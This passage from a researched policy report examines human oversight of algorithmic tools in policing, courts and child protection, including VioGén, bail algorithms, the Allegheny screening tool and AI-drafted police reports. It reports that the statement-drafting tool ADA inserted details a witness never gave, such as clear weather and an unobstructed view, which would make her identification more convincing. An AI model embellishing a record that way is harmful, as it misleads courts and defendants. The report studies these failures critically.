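The true difference in danger may have been larger still, because the police protect women in the higher bands and presumably prevent some killings. If a tool put nearly every woman in mortal danger into the top band and the police then saved almost all of them, most of the women who were still killed could be ones the tool had rated as low risk. A count of killings would then make an excellent tool look useless.

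The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. Only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed. VioGén was built to predict repeated violence of any kind, and the ministry did not add a separate calculation for lethal attacks until 2019. That calculation can raise a woman's risk band automatically.

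Repeated attacks are a better test because there are more of them. About 8% of women rated negligible have reported being harmed again, as have 14% of those rated low, which is a lot for a band with that name. A 2017 study by the ministry's own team put VioGén's "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again than to one who isn't, so 0.5 would be no better than a coin toss. These figures also depend on the protection women received and on whether they reported the next attack. The BBC found that the ministry has rarely let academics use its data and that no independent audit has taken place, so nobody outside the ministry can produce much better figures.

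A single killing, such as Hemid's, can still show what information the police missed. Her neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them. Staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, and nobody interviewed them either. According to a police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to end her interview and go home.

### The 2025 overhaul

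In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a new version, VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her. Agencies should be able to share information more easily, and some women will get a personal protection plan.

That same month a woman named Lina told police in Benalmádena that her former partner was threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium and a court refused her a restraining order. She died in a fire at her home on 9 February, before her 30-day follow-up was due, and police arrested the former partner. The BBC reported afterwards that the "negligible" band had not yet been abolished, so it is unclear whether police had used the new version to assess her.

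Sanz Gallardo argues that a closed category such as "low risk" anchors an officer's judgement, so the officer interprets everything else the woman says in light of it. She thinks the overhaul will give officers more room for their own judgement. The longer interview might do so, because it could reveal facts that make an officer doubt the rating. Removing the lowest band does not help an officer who already doubts the rating, or one who has too many cases. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

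### What a 5% override rate means

Critics of VioGén treat the 95% acceptance rate as proof that police have handed the decision to a machine. They may be right, but the number fits very different situations. In the symbols used earlier, which the table's headings repeat:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × w

| Machine wrong (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs overturned (w) | Override rate | Wrong after review |
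|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 0% | 6.25% | 5% | 25% |

All the reviewers override the machine 5% of the time, but those in the top row are perfect, those in the middle row miss three-quarters of the machine's errors, and those in the bottom row only make things worse. A manager who sets a target for overrides, high or low, could therefore reward any of these groups.

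To tell them apart, an agency has to find out which outputs were wrong. A useful definition is that a risk rating is wrong if the facts an officer could reasonably have discovered would have put the woman in a different band. A later attack doesn't by itself make the rating wrong. If 14% of women in a band are attacked again, those attacks are consistent with the risk the band represents. Specialists could apply the definition by reassessing a random sample of cases without seeing VioGén's rating, including cases where officers did not change it.

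### Judges who override

Researchers can assess overrides more directly in American bail courts, where the law gives judges a narrow task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges were supposed to release most defendants before trial and detain those likely to miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm scored both risks from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

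Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues worked around this by relying on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the later conduct of those defendants shows roughly how everyone below that score would have behaved. From this, Angelova and colleagues estimated how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released as many defendants as a particular judge did, choosing them by score alone. If more of the people the judge released missed court or were rearrested than this estimate, the judge's choices had added errors.

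When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override.

The more and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the court could not have identified the more accurate ones by counting overrides. The two groups also had about the same years of experience, though the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could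 afford bail, none of which the algorithm considered. The less accurate judges also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable improvement in results.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that about six of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm, but they warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performs. The court therefore cannot reliably use these estimates to let only the best judges override the algorithm and make the others follow it.

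A sentencing judge may have good reasons to depart from a risk score that have nothing to do with predicting crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. There was no detectable gain in public safety, and courts imprisoned no fewer people. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of this to leniency towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as likely to reoffend. Those overrides were mistakes if the only aim is to prevent crime, but if youth makes a person less to blame, as many judges believe, the judges were considering something the tool did not measure. An agency has to decide which reasons for an override are legitimate before it can count the bad ones.

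### Child-protection staff who override

Studies of child-protection hotlines give a more favourable picture of overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses government records to score each report of neglect from 1 to 20, according to how likely the child is to be removed from home. Staff decide whether to send an investigator, but if the score is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval not to send one.

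For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, and Green cited this evaluation as evidence that people can catch errors. Staff had become more likely to follow the scores after the tool was introduced, but they followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones. They could do this because the fault was in the calculation of families' past contact with the agency, and staff could look up the correct records themselves. Staff also sent investigators to some families with low scores, based on their experience and outside information, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020).

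Another study of the same tool, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, compared what staff decided with what the algorithm would have decided by itself. The gap between black and white children in the rate of investigation was smaller in the staff's decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because nobody intended the tool to run without people. They compared decisions before and after its introduction instead. Before it, reports about black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.)

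Both results can be right because they use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compare staff and tool together with the tool alone, and so credit the staff, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the combination with staff alone, and so credit the algorithm. If both are right, staff and tool together treated black and white children more alike than either would have separately. A smaller gap could still mean worse decisions if it came from investigating the wrong families, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found that staff made fewer errors of both kinds for both groups after the tool's introduction. They judged errors by which children were later removed from home, an imperfect measure because the agency itself influences removals.

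For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. As part of a randomised trial, some teams had access to a risk score from 1 to 20, which they looked at only after reaching an initial decision.

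The score changed two decisions. In one, a team that was about to dismiss a report of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and looked again at some unexplained cuts. Otherwise, the caseworkers welcomed a score that matched their judgment, ignored one in the middle of the range, and found reasons to discount one that contradicted them. They said that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. These objections were often reasonable. The tool did not use the current report, so a child injured last night could get a score of 1 if the family had no history.

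Eiermann and colleagues did not measure whether the caseworkers were right, and there is some reason to doubt that they were. The caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own judgement, although a score that leaves out the current report is just as incomplete when it matches. Some also explained scores by the parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. Reviewers need to know what information a tool uses before they can soundly object that it leaves something out.

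### What good overrides had in common

In the bail court and in Allegheny County, the successful overrides used information the machine lacked or had wrong. The better judges considered mental health and drug use, and the hotline staff looked up the correct family history. The information also had to matter for the outcome. The less accurate judges had extra information too, but gave too much weight to weak signs, such as an address in another state.

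Reviewers do worse when they reweigh the machine's own inputs. The bail algorithm already counted prior arrests and convictions, using weights drawn from data on many defendants. A judge who thinks one defendant's old convictions should count for more is redoing the part of the task that the algorithm does best. The judge can instead consider information the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's place in a drug treatment programme starting on Monday.

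An override form can make this distinction by asking which fact the tool lacked or got wrong, and how the reviewer learned it. An officer who raises a woman's VioGén band because a neighbour described earlier beatings can answer easily, while a judge who overrides the tool because last week's headlines made him nervous would struggle to. The form should also leave room for reasons of principle, such as a young defendant's immaturity, so that reviewers don't have to present them as predictions. It should be short, or tired reviewers will accept the tool's output to avoid the paperwork.

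### Training and time

Training often leaves out much of what a reviewer needs for such an override. Caseworkers in Douglas County had three hours of training. They learned that the score left out the current report, which was probably the most useful thing to know about it. But several admitted that they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant. In Virginia, where risk scores came with sentencing recommendations, only 29% of surveyed judges were "very familiar" with the tool, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018).

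Reviewers need to know how their own overrides turned out, as well as how the tool works. The bail judges had training in the scoring system and could get the full list of factors, but most of them still made things worse when they overrode it. Before the Allegheny tool arrived, hotline staff never learned what happened to families after they decided whether to send an investigator. Without that feedback, a reviewer can repeat the same mistake for years without noticing, which may be why experience made so little difference among the judges.

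Most reviewers in Spain lack training about violence rather than about software. Chelo Álvarez, who leads an association of former victims, told AlgorithmWatch that officers should avoid asking blunt questions or making the woman feel under investigation. One woman interviewed by the New York Times kept getting low ratings because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. Her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her. Better questions improve both the score and the officer's own judgement, so this training would help even if officers never overrode a score.

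Reviewers need time for the same reason. Bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city usually lasted less than five minutes. The judge had generally decided beforehand from a printed report and asked the defendant nothing, leaving little chance to learn what the report had left out. Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. But more time with the same evidence may not help much. Police interviewed Escarraman for about five hours, and VioGén still rated her risk as negligible. Officers in Hemid's case would have learned more from half an hour with her neighbours than from a longer interview with her while she was exhausted. When agencies plan staffing, they should therefore allow time for at least one enquiry outside the file in doubtful cases.

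Reviewers also need enough resources to support the people whose ratings they change. An officer who raises a woman's rating to extreme risk commits colleagues to guarding her day and night. If the station has nobody to spare, the officer has a strong reason not to raise the rating, despite having the formal authority to do so.

### Who takes the blame

Even a reviewer who thinks the machine is wrong may follow it to avoid blame. Suppose a reviewer considers only blame, and weighs it as the earlier threshold formula weighs harm. If accepting a wrong output and overriding a right one bring equal blame, the reviewer overrides whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, the reviewer overrides only when the machine is at least 80% likely to be wrong, and many errors will get through.

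*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this in Kentucky. Judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The predictions stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about the defendants, but the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if the defendant commits a crime, though some judges may simply have treated the recommendation as an instruction.

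Putting reviewers under more public pressure does not obviously help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. More defendants had spent time in jail for little apparent benefit, since missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed.

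The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who absorbs the blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told the New York Times that when VioGén succeeds the system gets the credit, and when it fails the blame falls on the human who should have been monitoring it. Police chiefs who blamed their investigators for wrongful arrests after face matches followed the same pattern.

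The idea can also excuse reviewers who really are careless. Blame should depend on how much control the person had. An officer who had the neighbours' statements and an hour to read them, but ignored them, deserves much of the blame. If the officer had 100 other cases, no specialist training and a screen showing "low risk", whoever arranged the work deserves more of it. In 2020 Escarraman's family won a judgment against the Spanish state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her, which put the legal responsibility on the institution.

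An agency can make reviewers less inclined to accept the machine's recommendation by investigating bad outcomes in the same way whether or not the reviewer followed it. If it investigates only overrides that go wrong, staff will soon stop overriding. The caseworkers in Stapleton's workshops already expected to be blamed if they departed from a score and a child died. A written promise to support overrides made in good faith and for a recorded reason would help, provided managers still keep it when an override ends in serious harm.

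### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed their guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. By his account in The Baltimore Banner, officers ordered him to the ground, handcuffed and searched him, and found only an empty Doritos bag.

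The alarm came from Omnilert, a program that looks for guns in the pictures from about 7,000 school cameras. Trained staff in the school system's central safety department check each alert and either validate it, in which case they call the police, or cancel it. In this case they cancelled it. A joint statement by the schools and the police, printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, gives the timeline:

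| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

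Three people checked the picture, reached the right answer within two minutes and had the authority to cancel the alert. But Omnilert had also sent the alert to school administrators, "for awareness purposes". According to KRDO, a school spokesperson said that administrators also received notices of cancellations, but that the principal didn't immediately realise this alert had been cancelled. She raised the alarm 11 minutes after the review had ended. The published timeline includes no message from the reviewers to the police station, although one of the three worked with the police department.

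By the time the alarm reached the officers on the street, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which gave them good reason to expect a gun. The report left out the two most important facts, that a camera had flagged the object and that three people had dismissed it. Officers who knew this would have had almost no reason to expect a gun.

In response, the schools will cover Omnilert notices in annual staff safety training, have principals call the head of safety with any concerns, and remind school police officers of the after-hours procedure. The Baltimore Banner reported that both the company and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. That is true of the software in a narrow sense, since it is meant to flag possible threats for people to check. But the design also sent unchecked alerts to people who were not responsible for checking them, and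 relied on those people to notice a second message. Blaming the principal for missing that message would be a small example of Elish's crumple zone, even though she could have called the safety department before calling anyone else.

A better design would show an alert only to the reviewers until they decide. The review in this case took at most two minutes, but if the gun had been real, people could have died in that time. If the schools think that delay is too dangerous, they could send the alert at once, marked as unchecked. If the reviewers then cancel it, the schools could replace it with the cancellation on every screen and ask each recipient to confirm that they have seen the change. They could also send cancellations straight to the police control room, so that a dispatcher who takes a call about a gun at a school can see whether someone has already looked at the picture.

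## Checking reports and conversations produced by general-purpose AI

The reviewers in Baltimore County only had to decide whether a picture showed a gun, whereas an officer checking a page of text from general-purpose AI has to check dozens of statements and notice what is missing. General-purpose AI uses large language models to follow written instructions for many different tasks. *LLM Evaluation PROBabLE Futures Policy Brief* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists possible uses in British policing, including translating interviews, writing witness statements and summarising evidence for charging decisions. According to the New Statesman, police chiefs say AI will do six million hours of work a year, equivalent to freeing up 3,000 officers, but the real saving depends on how long officers spend checking the output.

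### Why text is harder to check than a score

Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a program called ADA, which turned recorded video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) compared some of these statements with ones officers had written from the same interviews. In one of ADA's statements, a man took the phone from a woman's hand and disconnected her emergency call, but in the officer's version he knocked it out of her hand. Both versions are plausible, and only the recording could show which is right.

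ADA also wrote "On a Sunday morning" where the officer had given the date, 18 February 2024. Nothing in the text shows that the date was left out, so a reviewer has to remember it or go back to the interview. Invented details can be just as hard to spot. In another case, ADA added that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view of two people outside a house. The witness had said neither, but both would make her identification of the two people more convincing in court.

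Small error rates also add up over a page. If reports each contain 60 factual statements, and each statement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 45% of the reports would contain at least one error. If officers caught half of the errors, that share would fall to 26%, and if they caught 90%, it would fall to 6%. These figures don't count omissions.

### Can police have both speed and safety?

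*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that police cannot have both the time these tools promise to save and the safety of human review. Relins and Birks contrast AI summaries with risk scores. A social worker decides whether a risk score makes sense given other facts about the family, without recalculating it. But when general-purpose AI summarises a case file, it does the reviewer's own analysis. To find a mistake in the summary, the reviewer must repeat that analysis, unless they already know the correct one and so did not need the summary. Relins and Birks conclude that the tool saves time only to the extent that people check less.

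This argument is convincing when a supervisor reads a summary of 300 pages that nobody has read. It is less convincing when an officer writes up an incident, because the officer was there and already knows much of what happened, but still has to type it. A tool that does the typing can therefore save time even if the officer checks every sentence. Some facts, such as a name or a car's registration number, are also quicker to check than to find and write down.

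Keeping the recording allows a full check of the draft, but the check is not always quick. If the software links a sentence to the moment in the recording it came from, an officer can check that sentence in seconds. To find out what the draft omitted, the officer has to rely on memory or play the whole recording, which might last 40 minutes.

Narrowing the task helps more than Relins and Birks allow. They want regulators to treat any system built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task looks. But if a model only extracts registration numbers from transcripts, an agency can compare a thousand of its answers with the correct ones, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. A task this simple may not need a language model, though. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird suggest trying such tools on simpler cases, like shoplifting, but add that templates might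 work just as well. This supports another recommendation from Relins and Birks, to use a purpose-built tool whenever one is available.

They also want police to pause operational use until researchers have developed ways to test these models on particular policing tasks. Some of that testing has begun for police reports.

### From body camera to signed report

The best-known tool for drafting reports is Draft One, which the body-camera manufacturer Axon launched in April 2024. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, and an investigation by EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describe how it works:

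1. The officer records the incident, ideally describing aloud anything that the microphone would miss.
2. Software transcribes the audio. It does not process the video.
3. The officer enters the type of incident, its severity and whether there was an arrest.
4. A version of ChatGPT writes a narrative, with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in.
5. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that they have reviewed it.
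6. The officer copies the text into the department's records system, unless the department uses Axon's own.

(EFF is a digital rights group and campaigns against AI-written police reports.)

Errors can begin with the transcript. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that Whisper, a widely used transcription model, transcribed routine traffic stops well but repeated phrases or missed key details in chaotic scenes. Such scenes often involve police use of force, when the exact words matter most.

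The audio also leaves out whatever nobody mentions. A deputy chief in Anchorage, Alaska, quoted by EFF, said that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", the recording would not show that they had seen it. Telling officers to narrate fills some of these gaps, but it also puts their interpretation on the recording. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", the draft may state this as fact, even if the video shows a man scratching his side.

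### Does it save time?

Axon advertised that officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, spent 82% less time writing reports. Adams told Proof News, in *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that he suspected the number was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. Axon also claimed that officers in trials saved about an hour of paperwork a day, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024).

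Adams and colleagues tested Draft One with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 of them to use it and compared how long each group took from opening a report to submitting it. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference.

The study's main estimate is too imprecise to show by itself whether Draft One saves time. Officers with the tool took 30 minutes less on average, but the 95% interval runs from about 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more, because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. Without the longest 5% of reports, officers with the tool took about three minutes longer, with an interval from four minutes less to ten minutes more. Officers without the tool averaged 47 minutes on these reports, so a large saving on ordinary reports is unlikely. Draft One may still shorten the writing itself, because much of the 47 minutes can go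 on entering details of each person and piece of evidence, which the tool does not do.

In Hertfordshire, ADA took two or three minutes to produce a draft, but officers then had to correct it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimate that using ADA added 18.5 minutes of work per incident. They had few cases and tested only the first version, which the developers have since replaced. An officer with dyslexia reported a "huge" time saving, while some experienced officers found it quicker to write the statement themselves.

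Writing a statement also helps an officer check it. One Hertfordshire officer explained that officers notice gaps as they write and ask the witness about them. ADA produces its output only after the interview, when it may be too late to ask.

Manchester and Anchorage stopped using Draft One in 2024, according to Techdirt. The trials used early versions, and language models have improved greatly since. Drafts from better models should need fewer corrections, but officers will still have to read them, and may read them less carefully if they rarely find a mistake.

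### Does it write better reports?

To compare report quality, Axon had 24 outside experts each rate ten narratives without knowing which ones came from Draft One. According to Adams and colleagues, the company reported that Draft One's narratives had better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

A later experiment by independent researchers was less favourable. Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial, again without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors could not distinguish the two kinds and rated them about equally overall, but they judged the AI-assisted reports less accurate. The ACLU, which opposes the technology, quotes Adams as saying that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile for accuracy to the 36th.

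The evidence for lower accuracy is modest. The result would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.038), but the researchers tested several qualities, which makes one such chance result more likely. The experiment also measured accuracy by the supervisors' opinion, so it does not establish how many statements contradicted the recordings.

More worryingly, supervisors approved about 22% of reports of each kind, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones as less complete. A department may therefore be unable to rely on supervisors to catch what officers miss. Supervisors were not at the incident, and an incomplete report can still read well.

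### What happens to the first draft

When an officer pastes Draft One's text into another company's records system and closes the window, the first draft disappears. An Axon product manager quoted by EFF said this was deliberate because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replies that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines text from two sources. EFF's argument is stronger, because only the first draft shows which words the officer chose and which the officer merely accepted.

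Some departments cannot identify which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida puts a disclosure at the bottom of each AI-assisted report, and a search for it found more than 3,000 reports written over about four months.

In Hertfordshire, by contrast, police must disclose that the first transcript exists if a case goes to court, and supply the amended versions so that both sides can see the changes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect this to add at least three documents per case, which officers must list and, on request, redact and supply. Axon's "headaches" are therefore real, but the extra work lets the defence see what changed.

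American states have begun to regulate police reports written with AI. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires agencies to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. They must also record who used the AI and which recordings it drew on, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The law also requires disclosure, which Fluent Nonsense's blog *The Paperwork Revolution* describes as a label on every page. Before the bill passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply. Utah's weaker law, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification but not a stored draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept any police narrative written with AI.

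### How a drafted report affects a defendant

Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports shape decisions long before any trial, including those about probable cause, pretrial detention, the exclusion of evidence and plea bargains. A police report is also often the only official account of an incident, as the ACLU (2024) notes in a white paper on AI-assisted reports.

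EFF asks what happens if a suspect says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. Suppose an officer tells him that a neighbour saw him at the back door, he says "yeah", and the AI draft records that he admitted being there. The officer remembers the conversation much as the draft describes it and signs. The prosecutor reads about the admission and offers a plea deal, and the man's busy lawyer advises him to take it.

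If police kept the recording, the defence lawyer can use it to show that the "yeah" was ambiguous. But without the AI's first draft, the lawyer can't establish whether the officer decided that it was an admission or left the AI's wording unchanged. The answer affects how far a jury should trust the rest of the report. If the officer changed nothing in four pages, the officer's signature is weak evidence that anyone checked them. First drafts from many cases could also show that the tool often turns "yeah" into an admission, which no single defendant could discover.

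Cross-examination also becomes less useful. A lawyer normally tests a report against the officer's memory, but an officer who reads the AI draft first may later remember the draft rather than the event. The ACLU doubts that this problem can be solved even in theory, though it is smaller if officers record their own account before they see the draft.

The same weakness can hurt victims. ADA put the word "insidious" into the statement of a witness who had not used it. If she speaks very differently in court, the defence can suggest that the account is not hers. A statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, so her agency also depends on someone checking the statement.

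### AI call-takers and translators

Many American emergency centres also run non-emergency lines, and some use AI to answer them. In August 2025 TechCrunch reported that more than a dozen centres were using a voice agent from the start-up Aurelian. It takes the details of noise and parking complaints, and transfers the caller to a dispatcher if it detects an emergency. In Britain, Thames Valley Police and the Hampshire force launched a text assistant called Bobbi in November 2025. It answers non-emergency questions and hands over to staff if it can't answer or the user asks for a person.

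Here the software decides when a person gets involved. An officer sees every drafted report, but a dispatcher may never hear a call the agent has handled. A woman whose violent partner is in the room might pretend to complain about parking. If the agent doesn't pass her call to a dispatcher, it in effect lowers the call's priority without human review, which is the more dangerous of the two errors in the earlier ambulance example.

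Most public information about these agents comes from vendors and the agencies that bought them, and the best-known trials of AI on emergency calls tested alarms that detect only cardiac arrest. A vendor's figure for calls completed without a person measures how much work the agent does, but not how many of those calls needed a person. Listening to a random sample of calls would not reveal much either. Suppose one in 500 calls to a non-emergency line is really an emergency, and the agent transfers 95% of these. It would miss ten emergencies in 100,000 calls, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none of them. A centre would do better to look for calls that the agent completed shortly before police or an ambulance went to the same address.

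Relins and Birks's argument is strongest for translation. Emergency centres have traditionally added a human interpreter to the call, which can take time. Newer software shows the handler a translation of the caller's words and reads out a translation of the reply. A handler who speaks no Vietnamese, for example, cannot directly check translations to or from it, and redoing them would require a human interpreter.

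The handler can still check a few vital facts by asking the caller to repeat the address or to say yes or no when asked if the patient is breathing. The software can also start translating while an interpreter joins, so that having the interpreter check the translation causes no delay. Agencies need to test each language separately. In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate preserved the meaning of 94% of hospital emergency department instructions in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. Translation software has improved since, but the study tested written text, and a frightened caller on a bad line is harder to translate.

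### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from each sentence to the recording | Inventions and misquotations | Omissions and anything nobody said aloud | Time to follow the links |
| Compulsory edits | Officers who sign without reading | Errors away from the required edits | Irritation, and a habit of clicking through |
| Stored first draft | Finding out later who wrote what | Errors at the time of signing | Storage and disclosure work |
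| Limits on the type of incident | Harm from errors in serious cases | Minor reports that become important later | Less use of the tool |
| Officer's own account first | Omissions and altered memories | Whatever the officer missed or misremembers | Much of the time saved |

Compulsory edits are the easiest safeguard to get round. Draft One can insert deliberate errors for the officer to find, and officers are supposed to fill in bracketed gaps, but EFF notes that they can quickly delete the gaps instead. A software bug let officers bypass such safeguards at least three times. Departments can also turn safeguards off, as Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses. Even when the safeguards work, an officer who has found the planted error may stop looking for real ones.

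Limiting AI to certain types of incident reduces the immediate risk. Oklahoma City's police, for example, began by using Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest. But Relins and Birks object that nobody can reliably tell in advance which reports will matter. Months later, a supervisor may read a routine report of a noisy argument when deciding whether a woman is in danger.

Hertfordshire's officers asked for a different kind of check in ADA's second version, in which they would confirm the people, places and times before the software wrote anything. These facts have definite answers, so an officer can check them quickly, and confirming them first keeps a wrong name from spreading through several documents.

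Of the five safeguards in the table, the officer's own account is the most useful for catching omissions, because the officer can compare the draft with it. The officer could dictate the main events for two minutes before opening the draft. If the department stored that recording with the first draft and the final report, a defence lawyer could compare all three with the video. Another tool, Truleo, can write the report from a voice message that the officer leaves. The officer then checks the text against what they have just said, which is much easier than checking it against an hour of body-camera audio.

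## Giving the people affected notice, reasons and a way to contest

Storing the first draft of a police report helps a defendant only if somebody tells him that software wrote it. People also need to know when a face match or risk score was used in their case, because they can't challenge evidence they don't know about. They may also lose a job or a home before anyone listens to them.

### Four things to measure

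A police force or court could measure a person's power to understand and influence a decision by recording four facts about every case.

| Question | What to record | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone tell the person that a machine played a part? | The share told, and how long after the decision | An unreadable notice still counts |
| Could the person respond before officials acted? | The share whose answer somebody checked first | Asking without checking looks like a response |
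| Could the person get the decision changed? | The share who challenge it, and the share of challenges that succeed | Few challenges may mean that few people knew |
| How long did the restraint last meanwhile? | Days in custody, under conditions, or away from home or children | An average hides the longest cases |

For a victim who asks for protection, the last row becomes the number of days without it.

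The first three figures need to be read together. Suppose a system wrongly affects 1,000 people in a year. The police tell 40% of them, a quarter of those challenge the decision, and half of the challenges succeed. The police can then truthfully report that half of all challenges succeed, although only 50 of the 1,000 people had their decisions corrected. If the police told 80% of people and nothing else changed, they would correct 100 decisions, compared with 75 if they still told 40% but the success rate rose to 75%.

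### Jalil Richardson's 86 days

The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, accused Jalil Richardson of selling a stolen car, and he fared badly on all four measures. According to his account in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, he first heard of the warrant when he called the police to his home in Charlotte, North Carolina, about an unrelated disturbance. The officers who came arrested him. He spent 33 days in a local jail and then, by Reason's count, another 53 in Jacksonville.

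Florida prosecutors said that the face match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the standard American law requires for an arrest, which is much lower than the proof needed to convict. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* reports that the prosecutors dropped the charges after the man's lawyer supplied timesheets placing him at work in North Carolina. In effect, he had to prove he was somewhere else to get out of jail before a trial, where the state would have had to prove his guilt.

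The sheriff's office replied that both witnesses had spent about half an hour with the man who sold the car, and that a judge had found probable cause. Those are fair reasons for suspecting Richardson, though the line-ups had the same weakness as Dillon's because police built them around a match. But Richardson says that nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. A detective could have asked his employer for the timesheets before seeking a warrant, and they were harder for Richardson to get once he was in jail.

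Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest. When prosecutors dropped the case, the family was staying with friends. The harm from an arrest can therefore continue after the case ends, and an agency that counts only days in custody will underestimate it.

### Angela Lipps and the false identity card

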